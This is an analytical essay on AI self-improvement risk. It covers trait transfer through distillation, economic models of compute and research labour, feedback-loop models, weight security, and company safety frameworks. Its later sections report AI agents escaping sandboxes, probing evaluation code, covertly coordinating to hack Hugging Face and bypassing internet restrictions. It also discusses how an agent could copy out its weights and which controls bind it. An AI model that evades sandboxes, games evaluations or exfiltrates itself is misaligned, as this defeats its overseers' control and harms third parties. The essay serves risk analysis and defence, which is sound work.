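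A developer can prevent this by not training on the assistant's answers, a rule the Scientist AI design already includes. If the answers are too useful to discard, the developer could use them only to train models with different starting weights and training data. That should weaken the effect, but Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, and a research assistant mostly writes prose. Paraphrasing the answers might also help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that it destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

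Companies often train one model on another's token probabilities instead of its finished text, which makes transfer easier. When Tang and colleagues did this, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. A laboratory that wants to limit this transfer would do better to save only the text of its assistant's answers.

Methods for detecting the problem are still new. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions several that can identify the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset. It also describes a method that keeps a trait out of a model's answers when only a minority of its training datasets carry it, although the model still learns the trait.

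The same mechanism might also undo a data filter. A developer might keep machine learning out of a restricted model's training data, then fine-tune the model on chemistry answers from an unrestricted relative. Some machine learning ability could transfer along with the chemistry, but probably not much. The traits that have transferred this way so far are preferences, simple habits and narrow skills, and a whole field of knowledge is much more to transfer. The two models would also have been trained on different data, and such differences weakened transfer in Tang's experiments. The developer could check by training a second copy of the restricted model on similar answers from an unrelated model and comparing the two copies, but this would reveal only the differences that someone thought to test for.

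## How far research skill can replace computing power

An AI system's idea for improving AI normally needs testing, whether the system or a person carries it out, and testing takes computing power. A developer could therefore limit a system's computing power without restricting its knowledge. How well that works depends on whether research skill can make up for the missing computing power. If a good enough researcher can make the same progress with a tenth of the experiments, the limit achieves rather little.

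### The economists' formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula they also use for factories:

$$Y = \left(aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

In AI research, $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, $L$ is research labour (by people or AI systems), and $Y$ is the speed at which algorithms improve. The weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The exponent $r$ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-r)$. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one has limited use without more of the other.

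Take $a = 0.5$, keep $K$ at 1 and raise $L$ from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, $r$ is −1 and

$$Y = \left(0.5 + 0.5 \times 100^{-1}\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.505} \approx 1.98$$

Multiplying labour by a hundred slightly less than doubles the speed, and adding more labour can never raise it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, $r$ is 0.5 and the same increase in labour raises the speed to $(0.5 + 0.5 \times 10)^2 = 30.25$.

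| Elasticity | $r$ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | 250,500 | none |

Suppose a developer cuts $K$ to a tenth while $L$ stays at 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, the speed of progress falls by about nine tenths, from 1.98 to 0.20. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only from 30.25 to 26.6.

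With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula also gives only 1.98 for a laboratory with 100 times the processors and no extra skill. A developer could hold back research by withholding either skill or computing power if the two are strong complements, but would have to withhold both if they are substitutes.

The ceiling on speed doesn't limit how far research can eventually get, though, because a laboratory stuck at twice its old speed still makes progress.

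### Estimates from AI companies

For a long time the best available estimates came from other industries such as manufacturing, which is a poor guide to AI research because a laboratory can redesign its own experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, fixed computing power would limit research to about six times its present speed. The other estimates the paper considers put the limit anywhere from 2 to 100 times.

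Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of labour and computing power that gives it the research it wants. At that mix, the last dollar spent on either input buys the same amount of progress. If $w$ is the wage and $p$ the price of computing power, the formula then implies

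$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

so the elasticity shows up in how strongly companies react to prices. If computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 will use six times as much of it per researcher. A company with an elasticity of 0 won't change the ratio at all.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted two versions of the equation. In the raw-compute version, $K$ is simply the amount of computation used for research. In the frontier-experiments version, what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If $T$ is the computation it spends on training those models, the number of such experiments is

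$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

where $x$ allows for learning from smaller ones. If researchers can reliably predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size, $x$ is 1,000.

| Data used | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

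On the raw-compute version, skill replaces computing power easily. On the other version it can't replace it at all. (An elasticity below zero is impossible in this formula, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The opposite answers come from the same change in company budgets. Over the decade, AI companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. Computation was getting much cheaper, and buyers spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper only if they can easily use it in place of other things. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a single experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Spending a larger share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that a company can't do without it.

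Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They say all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but this slightly overstates how robust the raw-compute version is. When they changed how they calculated compute prices, its estimate fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements.

### Why the sample is weak

The sample is very small, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. DeepMind accounts for 11 of them. The headcounts include operations and product staff because the source doesn't separate them from researchers. Wages come from financial statements where those exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records.

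The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation for most companies and years. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would do no harm, because the error would be absorbed into the constant term, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The frontier-experiments version is affected most, because a fixed ratio of $K$ to $T$ means that the number of experiments never changes, and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship the equation is meant to estimate.

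Later evidence gives reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments use a third as much computation as final training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that AI companies use most of their research and development computation before the final training run, on work such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's computation in 2024. By one estimate, final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year, which would mean experiments used nine times as much as final training. Some of the difference from Whitfill and Wu's figure may come from different definitions of "training".

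Even perfect records might not show how far research skill can replace computing power. Compute prices fell in the same few years that models and companies grew, so a regression can't easily separate the effects of these changes. The companies may also have been unable to hire or get chips quickly enough to reach the mix of labour and compute they wanted. Nearly all the labour in the data was human, and an elasticity measured by adding people of roughly the same ability may not apply to AI researchers that think faster or have better ideas. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times.

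### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what works in a huge model by experimenting on small ones. If they can, a skilled system with a few processors could still make important discoveries.

Forethought is fairly optimistic about small experiments. It argues that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If an algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability and twice as many AI researchers. This doubles both $K$ and $L$ in the formula, which doubles $Y$ whatever the elasticity is.

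A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest models, and that their number won't rise if the largest models keep growing. Forethought replies that, if this were right, algorithms should have improved more slowly over the past ten years, because the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably, but they didn't. That is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, because with perfect complements nothing else could have made up for the missing experiments. It's weaker against an elasticity of, say, 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers over the same period.

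Some evidence supports the sceptics. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements evidently pay off mainly in large models, so someone who trained only small ones could easily miss them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that researchers looked for large-scale improvements because their companies were building ever larger models. With computing power fixed, they might have looked for and found other improvements.

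How far research skill can replace computing power probably depends on the type of improvement. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel needed timing tests but no training run. A new architecture may work well in a small model but fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, and they show why this could make progress speed up and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by about half, and further work on the first process achieves almost nothing.

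Forethought replies that research needs only one good route. If large experiments become the bottleneck, laboratories can work on better scaffolds, better data or better-designed small experiments instead. It guesses that $r$ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would restrict progress fairly little at first but a great deal later, as the table above shows. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training computation could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Forethought calls its post a rough research note, and the range is a judgement informed by conversations with researchers, so it shouldn't carry much weight as a measurement.

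AI companies' spending suggests that experiments are hard to avoid. According to Epoch AI, companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they have much less computing power than the leading companies and can copy some of their ideas. But this shows only that experiments are worth the money at today's prices and with today's researchers.

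### Is the feedback strong enough now?

By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu had joined Cunningham and six other economists and researchers on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or more computing power, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. For acceleration, the three links multiplied together have to exceed one:

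$$g \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $c$ is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, $e$ is how much research effort rises with capability, and $g$ is how much efficiency eventually rises with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. They put $c$ at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put $g$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, so that doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort.

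To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in output from AI. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or a 9% gain, per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

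This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as they say, and it could easily be wrong in either direction. If the gain is twofold rather than the self-reported fourfold, the 9% drops to about 4%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate instead of the threefold one, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models might add more per point.

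Scarce computing power would appear in this calculation as a fall in $e$. When AI systems produce more ideas than the laboratory can test, each improvement in the systems adds less to research. How quickly $e$ falls depends on the elasticity Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The newer *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves experimental computing power for future work, so it doesn't help determine how quickly $e$ falls.

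An experiment would help more than another regression. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with double the researchers, the computing power, or both. Ho and Whitfill had made the same general case in a 2025 post for Epoch AI, arguing that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise.

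### Feedback that takes time

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay. An improvement in AI speeds up research only after people or programs have tested it, built it into a new system and put that system to work. Let $x(t)$ be research capability at time $t$ and $\tau$ the delay, which Burtsev sets at half a year. Then

$$\dot{x}(t) = b\, f(x(t))\, e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

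The left side is the speed of progress. On the right, $b$ is the productivity of research without AI feedback, $f$ falls as the easier discoveries run out, and $\Phi$ is the boost from the AI systems of half a year earlier. Whether a small improvement grows or dies away from one cycle to the next depends on a reproduction number, much as in an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, q}{h}$$

Here $q$ is the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring, $\chi$ is the share of it that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $h$ is the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements amplify when the result is above 1.

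The baseline $b$ doesn't appear in this fraction. Extra computing power that only raises $b$ speeds up progress, but it also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so it doesn't make the system self-amplifying. Even with unlimited throughput, the delay limits the growth rate. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, a small lead can grow by a factor of at most $1.5^2 = 2.25$ a year. Computing power does affect $\mathcal{R}$ if a shortage of it keeps good ideas from being tested, because that lowers $\chi$.

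A system that knows more about machine learning should have a higher $q$ in this fraction, while limits on its access, such as restricted permissions, slow review and scarce processors, reduce $\chi$. Halving either has the same effect on $\mathcal{R}$ because the two are multiplied. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, $q$ is 3, $h$ starts at 2 and half of the gain gets through at first, so $\mathcal{R}$ starts at 0.75. It rises to about 1.06 as more of the gain gets through, then falls back to 0.75 halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve.

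Burtsev also shows that improvement can become self-amplifying across a group of laboratories even when it would not within any one of them. If two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and each receives 0.4 from the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the self-amplification threshold of 1. A developer that restricts its own system but publishes the results may therefore still contribute to a self-amplifying process elsewhere.

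The scenarios describe mechanisms and are no use as forecasts. Nobody has measured $q$, $\chi$ or $h$, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. Depending on $q$, the simulated time from human-level AI to something far beyond it ranges from less than half a year to more than 50 years.

### A laboratory and a single model

These estimates all describe how fast one or more whole laboratories can advance the best available algorithms. A restricted research system could change itself without advancing those algorithms. Fan's 27B model improved its own weights in a few hours on one graphics processor, and agents in PostTrainBench trained small models in ten hours. Even if the elasticity for a laboratory were zero, a system with one processor and the right permissions could make a lasting change of this size.

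A limit on computing power is much better at preventing rapid progress at the frontier than at keeping one model unchanged. To rule out small edits, a developer would have to limit computing power so tightly that a scientific assistant couldn't do ordinary work such as fitting a small chemistry model. Denying the assistant write access to its own weights and code would interfere much less with that work.

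The formula doesn't show that AI labour also depends on computing power. A company hires people with money, but it gets more AI labour by running more copies on more processors. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI does nearly all the research, a cut in total computing power reduces both $K$ and $L$, and when both fall by half, so does the speed, whatever the elasticity. Limiting only the processors for experiments leaves the AI labour in place, so the effect depends on the elasticity, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

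## How developers and regulators restrict access

A scientific assistant loses little usefulness without write access to its own weights and code, but the restriction works only if the computers enforcing it are secure. AI companies built most of their defences to stop people from stealing weights. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them, which is some evidence of how well a leading company restricts access in practice.

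### Security levels for weights

Developers still refer to a security scheme from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how to keep attackers from stealing a company's model weights. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company at SL1 can fend off amateurs. The talk *Security* describes SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. SL4 covers more routine operations by capable states.

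The scheme ranks human attackers and deals with theft of the weights. A thief has to copy the weights file, while a system that modifies itself has to write to the file or to a copy that somebody will later use. In principle, a company could guard its weights very well against copying and still let an internal agent overwrite them.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to attack and again proposes five levels. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but insights are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND notes that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND had spies and rival companies in mind, but the same difficulty applies to a restricted research system, whose useful ideas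 may be as short as the one-sentence edit the 27B model found in Fan's experiments.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Access to the model weights requires a second person's approval. Staff computers run only approved programs, and changes to important systems must follow a set procedure.

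Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This works because weights files are so large. If a file has size $S$ and the limit on outgoing data is $B$, copying it out takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{B}$$

Anthropic doesn't publish the real numbers, but suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights and outgoing data is limited to a million bytes per second. Copying the weights out would then take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the security team would have that long to notice. A 200-byte description of a better training method would leave in a fraction of a millisecond, so the limit does almost nothing to protect ideas, though it protects weights well.

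ASL-3 remained Anthropic's baseline in 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that the company will maintain or improve on these protections. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model to January, partly to strengthen the safeguards around its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the number of issues was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If that is right, other companies' systems probably contain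 thousands of similar flaws that a human or AI attacker could find with the same kind of search.

### Which measures also bind the model

Some of these measures restrict an AI agent working inside the company as much as they restrict a burglar, and others barely affect it.

| Measure | Effect on a human thief | Effect on an AI agent inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying slow and conspicuous | The same, since the limit applies to any sender |
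| Approval by two people | The thief needs an accomplice or a second stolen account | The agent needs to persuade or impersonate someone, unless it already has standing permission |
| List of approved programs on staff computers | Blocks most malicious software | Little, if the agent's job is to write and run new code elsewhere |
| Review of code changes | Stops a crude change by a dishonest employee | Covers every change the agent proposes, if reviewers read them properly |
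| Sandbox (an isolated computer for running a model's code) | Little | The main barrier between the agent and everything else |

Only the sandbox, the code review and, to some extent, the approval rule prevent a harmful change that stays inside the company. A limit on outgoing data would not stop an agent from altering its own weights in place, because the agent sends nothing out.

In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It explained in the policy's change log that the danger from models able to do AI research generally comes from "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than from someone stealing their weights. A model engaged in such sabotage is in the position of an insider.

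Anthropic now counts weight security among the measures that restrain its own models. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it under "blocking interventions" on internal use, alongside sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that stop an action before it takes effect.

### What OpenAI's agents reached in July

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills with fewer safeguards than its products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

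OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during a training run. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and by the next day they had extensive control over several clusters of its machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

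OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The analysis focuses on how the agents, which were supposed to work independently, used a secret message board to carry out the attack together.

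OpenAI's statement reports no change to any model's weights or to training code, but it does say that agents gained administrator access on 19 July to one of the company's research clusters, which ran the virtual machines for its experiments. METR and Redwood reviewed only the period from 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, so their review can't confirm what happened on that cluster. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its investigation.

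The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test, not to improve themselves. Nearly all the tasks they discussed during the attack were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The incident is good evidence that access controls can fail, but because of the agents' aim, we can't infer much from it about whether a model would use such a failure to modify itself.

The agents did, however, affect the weights indirectly through online training, without needing write access. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

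The slow response is at least as worrying as the break-in. An internal OpenAI team had seen signs of unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

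OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may slightly overstate how good the software is, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident had happened.

Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, tightened access to weights in general, and began building more isolated sandboxes. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, as it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning when they train or take tests with tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

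### A training run in September

The new controls didn't fully work. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, when agents probed American government websites.

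This incident was far smaller than the July attack. The reported action was one agent's query to a chatbot, not a change to weights or training code. But it happened during training, so if the answer had helped the agent earn a reward, the next update could have made such queries more likely. A query to another model can also supply knowledge that the developer left out of the agent's own model. An internet connection therefore leaves a gap in the restrictions on both what a research system knows and what it can access.

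OpenAI also responded faster to the September incident than it had in the spring, when agents used the internet for weeks before anyone responsible for security understood what they were doing. It disclosed the September incident within days and stopped the run in which it occurred.

### Could a model copy itself out?

If a model copied its weights to a computer outside the company, none of the permissions the company had set would apply there. Whoever controlled that computer, possibly the model itself, could then edit or retrain the copy.

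The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power, copying out its weights and keeping a copy running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI found that the best models' success rate on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The controlled test settings leave out many real-world obstacles, and AISI thought it unlikely that models could yet replicate themselves under real conditions.

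A success rate of 60% on separate skills also doesn't mean a 60% chance of succeeding at the whole thing. Suppose that replication takes five steps, and that a model has a 60% chance at each regardless of how the others went. Its chance of completing all five is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

If it can try each step three times, its chance at each step becomes $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 0.94$, and its chance of completing all five rises to about 72%. Real steps are not independent, and some may be much harder than the average test, but the example shows why fast detection matters. If a company shuts an agent down after its first failed attempt, the agent's chance of completing all five steps stays near what it would be with one try at each, whereas an agent that goes unnoticed for weeks can keep trying.

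Size also protects the largest models. Running the trillion-byte model from the earlier example would take at least 13 H100 processors just to hold it in memory. A model with a billion weights runs on a laptop, so this obstacle doesn't apply to the small models that some laboratories might want for a narrow scientific task.

AISI's figures predate the July incident, in which agents found credentials, broke into other companies' computers against real defences and kept their access for days. OpenAI doesn't report that any of the agents copied a model's weights out.

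### What sets off the rules

Companies decide how much protection a model needs by comparing it with thresholds in their safety frameworks. The European Union takes a broadly similar approach, backed by law. For a restricted research system, it matters whether these thresholds depend on what the model can do or on what it is allowed to access.

A model crosses the automated research threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Double that rate would mean two years'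 growth in one, or a factor of $9^2 = 81$.

Both versions measure capability, or its effect on the pace of research, rather than which files a model can change. In response, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development work, invest in ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports that outsiders review. For the industry as a whole, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls strong enough to restrain even the company's chief executive.

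Anthropic says it has crossed this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company says it made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". According to a document published a day earlier, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold by itself, though Anthropic calls this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier document is about a single model.

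It's less clear how much this obliges Anthropic to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy treats the industry recommendations as goals that no single company can promise to meet. It commits Anthropic to delay development mainly when the company clearly leads its competitors, or when all the competitors at that level already have strong protections.

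The same policy has a second threshold, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, that does include access as a criterion. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate capacity for pursuing goals and hiding what they do. Anthropic expects systems used inside AI companies to fit this description first, because they have an opportunity to influence how their successors are trained. The suggested safeguards include dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can reach and reviewing code. Of the triggers discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing whether a research system can modify itself.

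OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, because it could "create new challenges for human control of AI systems". The "High" threshold is a model that helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and such a model requires stronger security controls. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent better than human research scientists or by a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that lasts for several months. OpenAI says it would halt development at that point until it has worked out suitable safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't yet specify those safeguards.

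*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the speed-up test reacts too late. At five times the old pace, almost three years of progress would occur during the seven-month wait. The critique also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself and that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement precisely enough to measure it. It proposes an automatic halt once an independent body finds that models can complete tasks that take a person two months. The first objection is weakened because OpenAI could also declare the threshold crossed on the basis of a superhuman research agent, without waiting seven months. The objection to self-certification is harder to answer, and it also applies to Anthropic.

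Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar tests of capability. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version in September 2025, and the company updated the announcement in April 2026. In the September text, one threshold is a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A higher one is a model able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The framework pairs the first threshold with RAND's security level SL3 and the second with SL4. It also calls for a safety argument before Google uses such models widely inside the company, which is sensible because a research agent has its most sensitive permissions there.

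The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet these legal duties. Developers who sign it must assess several risks, including loss of control, and the code mentions self-improvement and self-replication as possible sources of that risk. They must also protect unreleased weights against insider threats, which explicitly include a model that copies itself out.

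| Framework | Trigger | What it measures | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Capability and its effects | Records of all critical work, external review; SL4 as a recommendation |
| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, extensive access, some capacity for concealment | Capability and access | Divided systems, restricted permissions, code review |
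| OpenAI, High and Critical | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher; fully automated research | Capability and its effects | Stronger security; a halt until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration; a whole team's work automated | Capability and its effects | SL3 or SL4, safety arguments for internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | More than $10^{25}$ operations in training | Computing power, as a stand-in for capability | Risk assessment; weight protection that covers the model as an insider |

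Nearly all of these rules would overlook a modest model with generous permissions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 27 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about half the European threshold. It would come nowhere near replacing a company's researchers either. Yet a model of that size edited its own weights in Fan's experiments. Nor do the thresholds respond when someone gives an existing model a better scaffold, unless the company happens to test it again.

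There is a reasonable case for measuring capability first. The rules exist to prevent catastrophes, and a small model finishing a few more of its mathematics answers is not a catastrophe. Permissions also change often, and an engineer can grant write access in a minute, so a rule triggered by access might take effect only after the damage is done. A company that knows its model is capable can build the protections beforehand.

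Tests can miss a capability, and the frameworks let each company interpret the results. Permissions are easier for an outsider to inspect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Evaluators with that access could ask for a list of every account, human or AI, that can overwrite a model's weights. None of the four frameworks uses such a list as a trigger.

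### Publishing the weights

All of these protections depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Many developers publish them for anyone to download, and the talk *Security* sets those models aside as "a whole other situation". Qwen's published weights made most of the self-editing experiments possible.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has full access to that copy. They can read and overwrite every weight, connect the model to any tools they like, and train it further, including to restore knowledge that the developer removed. The developer can withdraw its own copy, but it can't recall or correct downloaded copies. After an incident, a developer can change a private model's permissions, as OpenAI did in August, but it can't do so for copies of a published model that others have already downloaded.

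Publishing a model's weights also weakens restrictions on the model itself. Suppose a laboratory runs a published model as a research assistant and denies it access to the weights file on its server. If the assistant can reach the internet and use a processor, it can download the same weights, edit that copy and run it. The laboratory would also have to block downloads, control the processor and check which version of the model it is using.

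The European code requires a developer to protect a model's weights only until it makes them available for download, and it exempts models that are less capable than one already available. One company's decision to publish can therefore lower the security that the code requires of others. The exemption makes more sense for theft than for self-modification. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but a laboratory may still need to know that the copy it relies on hasn't changed.
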